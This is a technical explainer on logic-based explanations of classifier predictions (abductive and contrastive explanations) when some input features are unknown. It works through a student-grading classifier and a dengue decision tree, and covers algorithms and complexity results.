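# Explaining a Model's Output When Some Input Features Are Unknown

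## Classifiers, missing values and abductive explanations

A classifier uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "decline", a patient to "dengue" or "not dengue", or a student's marks to a grade. The description consists of features, the classifier's input variables, such as income, platelet count or exam mark. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to explain why a classifier gave a particular output, and its standard definitions assume that every feature has a value. In practice, some values are often unknown. Whoever runs the classifier must then decide both what to predict and what reason to give for the prediction.

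### Why values are missing at prediction time

A feature's value is often missing because nobody has done the test that would measure it. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of diagnosing cognitive impairment in adults. A decision tree (a classifier that works through a branching series of questions) trained purely for accuracy starts with a measurement from an MRI scan of the brain, but 77% of the patients have no scan. Most of them had probably shown no signs of impairment, so there was little reason to order one.

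Features may also be unknown because measuring them takes money, time or power. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) reviews research on which feature value to obtain next, and when to stop and predict. Ordering every test for every patient is expensive and can delay treatment, and a robot uses power and time for each measurement. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) adds invasive procedures, which doctors would rather avoid unless the prediction needs them, and information that people prefer to keep private, such as family income.

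Sometimes the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, consider a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so a missing answer is evidence of injury. Statisticians use the term "missingness mechanism" for the process that determines which values are missing.

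All this differs from the older and better-known problem of gaps in training data, where the analyst wants to fit a model to many incomplete records. A standard remedy there is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values, fits the model to each filled-in dataset, and pools the results. Catoire and colleagues point out that this generally cannot work at deployment, when the model already exists and a single person with missing values needs a prediction. Training data can also be complete when deployment data is not. Most methods in the survey by Aronsson and colleagues learn from complete training records, and values are missing only in new cases. However, the methods chosen for different stages interact. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), a simulation study of clinical prediction models, found that many common combinations of methods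 for development, validation and deployment led to biased or sub-optimal performance. It recommends that developers choose the methods for development and validation to suit the one used at deployment.

The explanation problem arises after training, when the classifier is fixed and whoever is explaining it can inspect it or at least run it. The missing values are in the single input being explained.

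### Inputs, completions and a classifier for grades

Darwiche (2023) argues in *Logic for Explainable AI* that, for the purpose of explaining decisions, a classifier is in essence a function from inputs to classes, whether it is a decision tree, a neural network or a model that computes probabilities. One of his examples takes the results of three medical tests, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant, and outputs "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90. Despite the probability calculation, this classifier is equivalent to a table that assigns a yes or no to each of the eight possible inputs.

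The features are numbered 1 to m, and the domain Dᵢ of feature i is the set of its possible values. The feature space 𝔽 is the set of all full inputs x = (x₁, …, xₘ), with each xᵢ drawn from Dᵢ. The classifier is a function κ that assigns a class κ(x) to every x in 𝔽. To allow for missing values, Béjar and colleagues add a symbol u, for "unknown", to every domain. A partially specified input z is a list in which each zᵢ is either an ordinary value or u. A completion of z is a full input that agrees with z wherever z has an ordinary value and has some ordinary value from the domain wherever z has u.

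A small invented classifier makes these definitions concrete. It comes from Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, and Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, reuse it with a different student. There are four features: a quiz mark Q, an exam mark X, a homework mark H and a mark R for an optional research project. Each runs from 0 to 10, and a student who skips the project has R = 0. The final score is

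S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

and the grade is A if S is at least 9, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2, and otherwise F. The project can therefore rescue a student but never hurt one.

In the version by Izza and colleagues, the student has marks (Q, X, H, R) = (5, 10, 5, 8). The weighted sum is 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, the project mark is also 8, and the grade is B. If the exam script had gone missing, the partially specified input would be (5, u, 5, 8), and its completions would be all inputs (5, X, 5, 8) with X from 0 to 10.

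### Why this prediction?

Take a complete input v whose class is c. A set W of features is sufficient if the values of those features in v guarantee the class c, whatever values the other features have:

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in W, then κ(x) = c.

Much of the literature calls such a set a "weak abductive explanation". The set of all features is trivially sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. It explains why the classifier made its prediction, and other authors call it a PI-explanation or a sufficient reason.

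For the student with (5, 10, 5, 8), the abductive explanation is {Q, R}, which gives the rule "if Q = 5 and R = 8, then the grade is B". When only these two marks are fixed, the weighted sum is at most 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, below the 9 required for an A, and the project mark keeps S at 8 or above. So S stays between 8 and 8.5 and the grade is B. If the other three marks stay the same, changing the quiz mark to 10 raises the weighted sum to 9.5, and changing the project mark to 10 raises S to 10. Either change makes the grade an A, so every sufficient set must contain both Q and R, and this input has no other abductive explanation.

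The explanation leaves out the exam, although it carries the most weight and the student got full marks in it, because the project and quiz marks are enough to guarantee a B. The project mark alone prevents a lower grade, and the weak quiz together with a project mark under 9 prevents an A.

This guarantee separates these explanations from more widely used heuristic methods such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which estimate the importance of features or the reach of a rule without proving anything about the classifier. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, describe two loan applicants who receive the same reasons, an age range and an income range, although the bank approved one and turned down the other. They report that earlier work found such clashes up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. By definition, a sufficient set cannot produce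 this clash, because any two inputs that share its values get the same class.

### Why not another?

A rejected applicant may care less about what secured the decision than about what could have altered it. For this there is the contrastive explanation: a minimal set Y of features which, if free to change while all the others keep their values, can change the prediction. The condition on Y is

there is an x in 𝔽 such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c,

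and minimal means, again, that the condition fails for every smaller set inside Y.

The student's B has two contrastive explanations, {Q} and {R}. A quiz mark of about 8.4 or more would alone have raised the grade to an A, as would a project mark of 9. Letting the exam and homework marks vary, even together, cannot change the grade, because the weighted sum cannot pass 8.5 and the project mark keeps the grade from falling below B.

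Under this definition, any change of class counts. The answer is different when someone asks about a particular alternative, such as "why not a C?" Lowering the project mark alone leaves the weighted sum at 8, which is still a B, so a C requires changing R together with either Q or X.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

With m features there are 2ᵐ sets to consider, which is over a billion for thirty features. A simple procedure avoids checking nearly all of them. It starts with the set of all features and goes through them one at a time, testing whether the current set would still be sufficient without that feature. If so, the procedure drops the feature permanently; if not, it keeps the feature. The set that remains at the end is an abductive explanation.

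For the grading classifier the test is easy. Raising a mark never lowers the grade, so it is enough to set the free marks all to 0, then all to 10, and compare the two grades. If they agree, every input in between has that grade too. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this shortcut for every classifier in which higher values never lower the class, and it needs only two runs of the classifier per feature, with no knowledge of what goes on inside. For (5, 10, 5, 8) the steps are:

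| Feature tested | Free marks at 0 | Free marks at 10 | Grades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0, 10, 5, 8) | (10, 10, 5, 8) | B and A | keep Q |
| X | (5, 0, 5, 8) | (5, 10, 5, 8) | B and B | drop X |
| H | (5, 0, 0, 8) | (5, 10, 10, 8) | B and B | drop H |
| R | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 10, 10, 10) | F and A | keep R |

The last two rows show that a dropped feature stays free. By the time the procedure reaches R, the exam and homework marks are free as well.

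A feature kept early in the procedure cannot become superfluous after others are removed, because sufficiency is monotonic: if a set of features is sufficient, so is every larger set that contains it, since fixing more values leaves fewer inputs to check. Suppose the procedure kept Q because the set without Q was not sufficient. Every later set is contained in the earlier one, so if a later set were sufficient without Q, the earlier set without Q would have been sufficient too. Each feature that survives its test is therefore still needed at the end, and one pass with m tests is enough. This monotonicity concerns sets of features, so the result holds for any classifier, even one in which higher marks do not always bring higher grades. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace the procedure to work from around 1990 on finding the source of a contradiction in a set of constraints, and note that some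 authors see it already in John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* of 1843.

The time a single test takes depends on the classifier. In general, an automated reasoner, such as a satisfiability solver, checks whether any input agrees with the fixed values but belongs to another class. If there is none, the set is sufficient. For decision trees, this takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. For random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, the problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice. In 2022, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still had no efficient method to report for neural networks.

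The order of the features can affect the result, though not for the student with (5, 10, 5, 8), whose only abductive explanation is {Q, R}. Izza and colleagues remark that a different order would give this student a different explanation, but this is a slip. Order does matter for a student with (10, 10, 5, 9), whose weighted sum of 9.5 and project mark of 9 are each enough for an A. If the project comes last in the order, the procedure drops the other three marks and returns {R}. If the project comes first, the procedure drops R and returns {Q, X}, because full marks in quiz and exam already bring the weighted sum to 9. Both sets are abductive explanations, although one is larger, because "minimal" means that nothing in the set is superfluous, not that the set is the smallest available. Finding a smallest one is a harder computation.

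### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

The same student's A has two contrastive explanations, {Q, R} and {X, R}. To lose the grade, she must do worse in the project and in either the quiz or the exam. Each of the abductive explanations, {R} and {Q, X}, shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and would no longer do so if it lost any of its features. This makes it a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, which are likewise minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this relationship holds for every classifier and every complete input, building on Raymond Reiter's work of the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

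If a set W of features has none in common with some contrastive explanation Y, then all of Y is free while W is fixed, so the prediction can change and W is not sufficient. Conversely, if W is not sufficient, then freeing every feature outside W can change the prediction, so those features include a contrastive explanation that has none in common with W. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that hit every contrastive explanation, meaning they share at least one feature with each, and the abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets. The same form of argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every abductive explanation.

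Duality implies that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a separate proposition. A bank that wants to know whether gender appears in any explanation of a refusal can therefore search whichever kind is easier to list. Ignatiev and colleagues also used duality to list all the abductive explanations of a prediction, whereas one run of the deletion procedure finds only one.

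### Features left out of an explanation

An abductive explanation already treats every feature it omits as free to take any value in its domain, even though missing values do not appear in these definitions. In the example, Q = 5 and R = 8 guarantee a B whatever the exam and homework marks are. If both marks had been unknown, making the input (5, u, u, 8), the grade and the explanation would have been the same.

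Tran and Fioretto (2023) reached much the same idea through work on privacy, in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*. In their example, a lender scores applicants by 1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income, with every feature scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive if the score is at least 0. An applicant whose job value is 1.0 scores at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 whatever the other two values are, and so doesn't need to reveal them. An applicant with a job value of −0.9 has to reveal at least one of the two. If the location value is 1.0, the score is at most −0.9 and the outcome is negative at any income.

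When the guarantee depends on a missing value, the known values may leave more than one class possible. There are four main ways to treat the unknown values in an explanation. The strictest requires the explanation to hold for every completion of the input. Another replaces single values with sets or ranges, which show how far a feature may vary before the guarantee fails. A third weights the completions by their probability and accepts an explanation that holds with high enough probability. The last, imputation, replaces each missing value with an estimate and then explains the filled-in input as if it had been complete.

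## Why completions of the same input can get different predictions

A classifier assigns one class to each full input. An input with unknown values corresponds to many full inputs, its completions, and nothing ensures that they all get the same class. Béjar and colleagues therefore extend the function κ to a function κ′, which maps a partially specified input z to a set of classes:

κ′(z) = {c : κ(v) = c for at least one completion v of z}.

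The set of possible predictions contains every class that the model predicts for at least one completion of the input. If it contains a single class, the missing values don't affect the prediction. If it contains several, the prediction depends on the missing values. The known values may still rule out some classes, and an explanation can then address the whole set. Béjar and colleagues leave aside the case where every class remains possible, because the known values then rule nothing out.

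### When the known values guarantee one class

If the set is {c}, every full input that agrees with z on the known features gets class c, which is the condition for those features to be sufficient for c. So the known values guarantee a class if and only if the known features form a sufficient set for it. Textbook definitions of a sufficient set start from a complete input v, but the condition depends only on the values of the features in the set, so any completion of z can serve as v.

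Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) state this equivalence for decision trees in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of classifier. Checking whether a prediction stays the same whatever values the unknown features take is the same problem as checking a candidate explanation, so an algorithm for one also solves the other.

Learning a missing value can rule out completions but cannot add new ones, so the set of possible predictions either shrinks or stays the same. If the known values already guarantee a class, measuring a missing feature later cannot change it.

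The guarantee covers only the class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that two inputs covered by the same abductive explanation can get the same class with very different levels of confidence. Two completions of one input can differ in the same way.

### Three students with one mark missing

In the grading classifier, the score S is the higher of the project mark and the weighted sum of the other three marks.

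A student whose exam script has gone missing has the marks (5, u, 5, 8). The weighted sum is 1.5 + 0.6X + 0.5, which lies between 2 and 8 depending on the exam mark X. The project mark is 8, so S is 8 whatever the exam mark is, and the grade is always B.

Another student did the exam, but nobody has marked the project yet, which gives the input (5, 10, 5, u). The weighted sum is 8, so the grade is A if the project mark is at least 9 and B otherwise. The set of possible predictions is {A, B}.

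The last student has also lost the exam script but skipped the project: (5, u, 5, 0). S is therefore 2 + 0.6X. An exam mark below about 3.3 gives an E, one from there to just under 5 gives a D, one from 5 to about 8.3 gives a C, and anything higher gives a B, so the set is {B, C, D, E}. The known marks still rule out an A, because full marks in the exam bring S only to 8, and an F, because S cannot fall below 2.

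Unknown marks affect the prediction only if κ still varies over the completions once the known marks are fixed. The students with (5, u, 5, 8) and (5, u, 5, 0) are both missing the exam mark and differ only in the last mark. The exam can't change the first student's grade, but it decides between four grades for the second. So the importance of the exam depends on the other values. It doesn't depend simply on how many marks are unknown, since a student with (u, u, u, 9) is missing three marks and is still certain to get an A.

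Béjar and colleagues illustrate the same point with a decision tree for dengue fever, adapted from a medical study. The tree uses body temperature and five blood measurements to sort patients into four classes, ranging from very unlikely to have dengue to very likely. One patient is missing two values, the temperature and the count of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell), and could be classed as either likely or very likely. Another patient is missing three blood counts but has a normal temperature and low values for platelets and hematocrit, and can only be classed as likely. If someone takes the first patient's temperature and finds 36.3 °C, that patient can also only be classed as likely, although the neutrophil count is still missing.

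### Asking about classes instead of listing completions

Running the classifier on every completion would give the set, but there can be too many completions to do this. Ten unknown yes/no features have 1,024 completions, twenty have over a million, and a single unknown real-valued feature has infinitely many.

Béjar and colleagues go through the classes instead. For each class c, they check whether some full input has the known values and gets class c, and if so, they add c to the set. For the grading classifier, this takes six checks, however many completions there are. Someone who only wants to know whether the prediction is settled needs just one check. They can fill the gaps in any way, run the classifier, and check whether some other completion gets a different class. How hard that check is depends on the classifier.

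#### Decision trees

In a decision tree, a full input follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf gives the class. If a node tests an unknown feature, the procedure follows every branch from that node. The classes at the leaves it reaches are the possible predictions, provided that at least one completion reaches each leaf.

That proviso matters because a tree may test a numerical feature more than once. A path that has taken a branch for platelet counts above 193 cannot then take one for counts of at most 143. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's algorithm gathers all the conditions on each feature, from both the input and the path, and keeps the path only if every feature has a value that satisfies all its conditions. This also lets the algorithm handle an input that gives only a range, such as a platelet count between 100 and 150.

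Checking a path takes time proportional to the number of features plus the length of the path, so checking the whole tree takes polynomial time. On a laptop, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's program took 5 milliseconds to decide whether given values guaranteed a class in a tree with 1,203 nodes and 401 features. For a tree with 6,003 nodes and 2,001 features, it took 126 milliseconds.

Checking the features one by one is enough because the feature space contains every combination of values. If each feature has some acceptable value, those values together form a completion. If some combinations cannot occur in reality, a leaf may pass this check even though no real case could reach it.

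#### Monotonic and linear classifiers

For monotonic classifiers, in which higher values never lower the class, the two-run shortcut of Marques-Silva and colleagues works for missing values too: fill all the gaps with the lowest values in their domains, then with the highest, and compare the two classes. For the three students, the two runs give:

| Input | Lowest completion | Highest completion | Possible grades |
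|---|---|---|---|
| (5, u, 5, 8) | (5, 0, 5, 8): B | (5, 10, 5, 8): B | B |
| (5, 10, 5, u) | (5, 10, 5, 0): B | (5, 10, 5, 10): A | A, B |
| (5, u, 5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 0): E | (5, 10, 5, 0): B | B, C, D, E |

When the two classes differ, they are bounds, and the classes between them may or may not occur. In the last row, C and D are possible because the exam mark can be anything from 0 to 10. If the examiners gave only 0 or 10, the two runs would still return E and B, but no completion would get a C or a D.

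Finding out which of the middle classes occur can take very long when many features are unknown. Béjar and colleagues state that their class-by-class procedure takes polynomial time whenever computing one explanation does, and cite the work on monotonic classifiers as an example. This claim seems too strong for a monotonic classifier with three or more classes that the user can run but not inspect.

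A classifier with ten unknown yes/no features might output "low" if fewer than five are yes and "high" if more than five are. If exactly five are yes, it also outputs "low", except that it may output "medium" for one particular combination. This classifier is monotonic, since changing a no to a yes in any combination with five yeses gives "high". But there are 252 such combinations, and in the worst case the user has to try all of them to learn whether "medium" is possible. With thirty features and a dividing line at fifteen, there are about 155 million. Two runs are still enough to decide whether the prediction is guaranteed.

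A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The sum is lowest when each unknown feature takes its lowest value if its weight is positive and its highest value if its weight is negative. If this lowest sum is above the threshold, every completion is classified as positive. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) applies this worst-case test to linear classifiers that can also decline to decide. The test's running time grows linearly with the number of features.

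#### Classifiers that need a solver

In a random forest, following every branch in each tree separately can give the wrong set of possible predictions. Suppose that x is unknown and lies between 0 and 10. One tree votes yes if x is above 5, another votes yes if x is below 3, and a third votes no because of the known values. Two yes votes would be a majority, but no value of x makes both of the first two trees vote yes, so the forest always predicts no. A correct method has to look for a single completion that produces the required votes in all the trees.

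A logic solver can check whether any completion of the input gets class c. It takes a logical formula that encodes the classifier, the known values and the requirement that the class be c, then searches for values of the unknown features that satisfy the formula. If it finds them, c is possible, and those values give one completion that gets c. If the solver proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, no completion gets c.

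Checking whether given values are sufficient to guarantee a prediction can take very long in the worst case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this check takes polynomial time for perceptrons, a simple kind of linear classifier, and for a family of decision diagrams that includes decision trees. For neural networks with several layers, the problem is coNP-complete. One completion with a different predicted class refutes the guarantee, and running the network on it verifies this. But no known method can confirm in polynomial time, for every network, that no such completion exists.

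*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists naive Bayes classifiers among the easy cases and reports practical limits for Bayesian networks in general. Naive Bayes classifiers combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent given the class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add nearest-neighbour classifiers to the easy cases. These classifiers give an input the majority class of the most similar training examples.

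*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) covers another easy case, a type of logic circuit for yes/no features. In such a circuit, the inputs to an AND gate never depend on the same feature, and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. The share of completions that get a yes can therefore be computed in one pass through the circuit. An unknown feature counts as one half, AND gates multiply the shares of their inputs, and OR gates add them. The prediction is guaranteed if the result is 0 or 1.

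Arenas and colleagues also design a query language in which users can define their own kinds of explanation. Queries can consult the classifier only by testing whether all completions of a partial input are classified as positive, or whether all are classified as negative. Together with comparisons between partial inputs, these two tests are enough to express abductive and contrastive explanations, as well as questions such as how few features would have to change to reverse a decision.

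### When a decision tree gets stuck for no good reason

A program may also fail to return a prediction even when all the completions agree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A classifier outputs 1 if two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A decision tree for this function can test either feature first, and the two possible trees give the same output for every full input.

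Suppose that x₁ is missing and x₂ = 0. Both completions, (0, 0) and (1, 0), get the prediction 0, so the prediction does not depend on x₁. The tree that tests x₂ first gives this answer immediately, but the tree that tests x₁ first cannot be evaluated past its first test. This difficulty comes entirely from the order of the tests, which the learning algorithm often chooses arbitrarily. If x₂ = 1 instead, the completions get different predictions, 0 and 1, and no rearrangement of the tree can resolve the ambiguity.

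Following every branch removes the false ambiguity. When x₁ is missing, the procedure follows both of its branches. One ends immediately in a 0, and the other leads to the test of x₂ and then also to a 0. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove the general result that two trees that compute the same function have the same sufficient sets, whatever their shape.

McTavish and colleagues convert a decision tree into a logical formula that lists combinations of values sufficient for each class, then simplify it with the Quine–McCluskey method. They prove that the simplified formula returns a prediction exactly when every way of filling in the missing features with values from their domains gives the same prediction. In those cases, there is no need to choose an imputation method.

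The drawback is that the simplification can be slow. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed trees with r pairs of features in which an explanation for a certain input has to include one feature from each pair, so there are 2ʳ such explanations. The Quine–McCluskey method generates all of them, although the tree has only 6r + 3 nodes. The software that McTavish and colleagues used took about 46 minutes on a tree of 39 nodes, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after more than 41 hours on a tree of 45 nodes. Their own test took 5 milliseconds on a tree of 1,203 nodes from the same family.

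They designed these trees to show the worst case, and McTavish and colleagues expect the conversion to be efficient for trees with few leaves. The formula has other uses, such as recognising equivalent trees, but computing it is a slow way to find out whether missing values matter for one input. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, McTavish and colleagues have since proposed a linear-time method for predicting with missing data, a problem that earlier work had already studied.

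### Certain answers and certain predictions

Database researchers faced a similar problem decades earlier. If some cells of a table are empty, each way of filling them all produces a different complete table, known as a possible world. A certain answer to a query is one that the query returns in every possible world.

Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to machine learning in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. In their setting, the training data has gaps but the input to classify is complete. Each possible world is a complete training set that yields its own classifier. The input has a "certain prediction" if all these classifiers give it the same class. With a partially specified input, the classifier is fixed and the input varies instead. In both cases, a result is guaranteed only if every way of filling the gaps produces it.

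Brute force is even less practical here, because each possible world requires training a new classifier. If a dataset has N records and each could have M versions, there are up to Mᴺ worlds. But for nearest-neighbour classifiers with two classes, Karlaš and colleagues can check whether a prediction is certain in time proportional to N × M. As with monotonic classifiers, checking an extreme case is enough. To see whether any world could produce a yes, they choose the version of each "yes" record that is closest to the input and the version of each "no" record that is farthest from it. If the classifier still predicts no, it predicts no in every world.

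When the possible worlds get different predictions, Karlaš and colleagues count how many of them support each class, which is more informative than a list of the possible classes. They also point out that any such guarantee assumes the true value is among the candidates. In the grading classifier, for example, a student with (5, u, u, 8) is certain of a B only because homework marks stop at 10. If bonus work could raise them to 20, full marks in the exam and the homework would bring the weighted sum to 9.5, and an A would be possible.

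Karlaš and colleagues use certain predictions, which further cleaning of the data cannot change, to decide which training records are worth correcting by hand.

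## Requiring the explanation to hold for every completion

Even when the known values leave several classes possible, an explanation can show which known values rule out the other classes. Béjar and colleagues develop explanations of this kind, which contain only known features and whose guarantees must hold for every completion of the input. These explanations don't require anyone to estimate missing values, choose a probability distribution or work out why values are missing, so wrong assumptions about these things cannot invalidate them.

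The standard definitions need only one real change. An explanation guarantees that the class belongs to a target set T, rather than guaranteeing a single class.

### Choosing the target set

The target set can come from the input or from the user. When it is computed from the input, it is the set of possible predictions, κ′(z). For the student whose exam script is missing, with marks (5, u, 5, 8), it is {B}. For the student whose project nobody has marked yet, with (5, 10, 5, u), it is {A, B}.

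A user can instead name the classes of interest, such as "B or better", as long as the known values guarantee one of them. The condition is

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = zᵢ for every known feature i, then κ(x) is in T.

A computed target set always meets this condition, but one chosen by a user may not. The student with (5, u, 5, 0), who lost the exam script and skipped the project, could have any grade from E to B. If she asks why she has at least a D, no explanation exists, because she may have an E. Béjar and colleagues mention imputing the missing mark or enlarging the target set until the known values guarantee a grade within it.

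Enlarging the target set T can shorten an explanation, because any values that guarantee a class in T also guarantee a class in every set that contains T. The computed target set for this student is {B, C, D, E}, and the explanation needs all three of her known marks. If either the quiz or the homework mark were free, the score could fall below 2, which is an F. If the project mark were free, she could get an A. If she only wants to know why she cannot get an A, the target set is {B, C, D, E, F}, and the explanation no longer needs the homework mark, since Q = 5 and R = 0 keep the score at 8.5 or below.

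Béjar and colleagues make the same point with their dengue tree. Once the patient's temperature is known, the tree can only predict "likely". A doctor who would treat "likely" and "very likely" the same way may still prefer an explanation that covers the two classes together.

### Explanations built from known features

A set W of known features is sufficient for T if

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = zᵢ for all i in W, then κ(x) is in T,

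and an abductive explanation is again a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of known features for which

there is an x in 𝔽 such that xᵢ = zᵢ for every known feature i outside Y, and κ(x) is not in T.

The unknown features can take any value in both conditions. An abductive explanation therefore has to hold for every value they might take, while a contrastive explanation only needs to hold for one.

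For (5, u, 5, 8) and the target set {B}, the abductive explanation is {Q, R} and the contrastive explanations are {Q} and {R}, the same as for the student with full marks in the exam.

For (5, 10, 5, u) and the target set {A, B}, the deletion procedure starts with the three known marks. The project mark is free from the beginning, so it runs from 0 to 10 in every test:

| Feature tested | Free marks at 0 | Free marks at 10 | Grades | Result |
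|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0, 10, 5, 0) | (10, 10, 5, 10) | C and A | keep Q |
| X | (5, 0, 5, 0) | (5, 10, 5, 10) | E and A | keep X |
| H | (5, 10, 0, 0) | (5, 10, 10, 10) | B and A | drop H |

The explanation is {Q, X}. With 5 on the quiz and 10 on the exam, the weighted sum is at least 7.5, so the student gets a B or better whatever the project score is.

Filling in the project mark first would have produced explanations that include a mark no examiner has given. With an imputed mark of 8, the grade is B and the explanation is {Q, R}. With an imputed 9, the grade is A and the explanation is {R}. Béjar and colleagues add that covering all the possible classes by imputation requires a separate explanation for each class, whereas {Q, X} covers both grades. The best argument for their approach is that every reason given to the student is a fact about her, and the conclusion does not depend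 on the missing mark.

### When a missing value becomes known

A second advantage is that the explanation stays valid as more information comes in. Béjar and colleagues prove that every abductive explanation of a partially specified input is also an abductive explanation of each of its completions, for the same target set. The explanation's features stay sufficient because a completion keeps all the known values. The explanation also stays minimal, because any smaller sufficient subset would contain only known features and so would already have been sufficient before the missing values were filled in.

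Suppose the lost exam script turns up and gets 5 marks, which makes the input (5, 5, 5, 8). The explanation {Q, R} still holds. {X, R} is now an explanation too, because an exam mark of 5 limits the weighted sum to 7 even with full marks in the quiz and the homework. In general, explanations stay valid when a missing value becomes known, though there may be new ones that use that value.

Conversely, if an explanation of a completion contains only known features, it is also an explanation of the partial input. Marking a feature as unknown therefore has the same effect as asking for explanations that do not use it. This makes the method useful even when no data is missing, for example when a bank must not give an applicant's family income as a reason.

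The theorem applies only if the target set stays the same. If the project in (5, 10, 5, u) later earns an 8, the grade is B. The set {Q, X} still explains why the grade is B or better, but it does not explain why the grade is exactly B, since a better project could have brought an A.

Contrastive explanations are less stable. For (5, u, 5, 8), the set {Q} is contrastive because a higher quiz mark could bring an A, but even with full marks in the quiz, the student would need an exam mark of about 9.2. If the exam mark turns out to be 5, no quiz mark can change the grade, and the contrastive explanation grows to {Q, X}. A student who takes {Q} as advice to resit the quiz may therefore not get a better grade. The theorem of Béjar and colleagues also covers this case. It says that every contrastive explanation of the partial input is contained in one for the completion, and that any added features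 were previously unknown.

Contrastive explanations also don't give new values that would change the prediction, even for complete inputs. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stricter alternative, which gives new values for some features and lists others that must keep their present values, so that the class changes whatever values the remaining features take. The definition assumes a complete input, but it also works for incomplete inputs if every feature that must keep its value is known. For (5, u, 5, 8), raising the project mark to 9 meets the definition because it guarantees an A regardless of the exam mark, while no new quiz mark meets it.

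A feature can also stop being indispensable when an unknown value becomes known. The quiz mark occurs in every abductive explanation of (5, u, 5, 8), but once the exam mark is known to be 5, {X, R} is an abductive explanation that doesn't include it.

### Finding one explanation, or all of them

The deletion procedure needs little change except that it starts with the known features instead of all features. Each test checks whether some input agrees with the fixed values but gets a class outside T.

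A dropped feature can take any value, just like an unknown one, so Béjar and colleagues treat each step of the procedure as a separate explanation problem, with more and more features unknown. They prove that the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations holds at every step.

They trace the procedure on the dengue patient who has no temperature reading or neutrophil count. The target set is "likely" and "very likely", and the known features are hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), lymphocytes, platelets and white blood cells. Taking the features in that order, the procedure drops hematocrit and lymphocytes and returns {platelets, white blood cells}. In the reverse order, it drops white blood cells and lymphocytes and returns {hematocrit, platelets}. Either pair of values guarantees that the tree classes dengue as at least likely.

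To list every explanation, Béjar and colleagues adapt an algorithm that uses a satisfiability solver to keep track of which sets remain to be examined. The solver proposes a split of the known features into fixed and free ones. If the class can leave the target set under this split, the free features include a contrastive explanation. If it cannot, the fixed features include an abductive one. The deletion procedure shrinks the relevant set to a minimal one, and the algorithm adds a condition that stops the solver from proposing a split that would lead to the same result again. For the dengue patient, one run goes as follows:

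| Free features | Can the class leave the target set? | Explanation found | Condition on later splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | yes | contrastive: platelets | platelets stay fixed |
| hematocrit, lymphocytes, white cells | yes | contrastive: hematocrit, white cells | at least one of the two stays fixed |
| lymphocytes, white cells | no | abductive: hematocrit, platelets | at least one of the two is free |
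| hematocrit, lymphocytes | no | abductive: platelets, white cells | at least one of the two is free |

The list is complete after four proposals because no split meets all the conditions. Platelets must stay fixed, so the last two conditions require both hematocrit and white cells to be free, which the second condition forbids.

The results also illustrate the duality, since each abductive explanation shares a feature with both contrastive ones, {platelets} and {hematocrit, white cells}, and would not if it lost either of its features. Béjar and colleagues prove that this relationship holds for all partially specified inputs when both kinds of explanation are restricted to known features. The contrastive explanation {platelets} again depends on a missing value, because a platelet count above 193 takes the patient out of the target set only for some neutrophil counts, such as those above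 4.9.

A similar search determines whether any abductive explanation includes a particular feature. The solver tries sets that contain the feature and returns yes once it finds one that is sufficient with the feature but not without it. Someone checking for bias can use this to check whether any explanation includes gender, without listing all the explanations.

### Hard models remain hard to explain

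Missing values do not make explanations harder to compute. Béjar and colleagues prove this separately for finding one explanation and for listing them all. In both cases, the algorithm runs the same kind of check on the classifier as it does for complete inputs, and with fewer known features it has fewer candidates to delete. They argue that if a family of classifiers allows explanations to be computed in polynomial time for complete inputs, it also does for partial ones.

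When the target set contains several classes, two runs of a monotonic classifier are enough if those classes are neighbours, like A and B. If the target set were {A, C}, the lowest completion could get a C and the highest an A while some completion in between got a B, which the two runs would miss.

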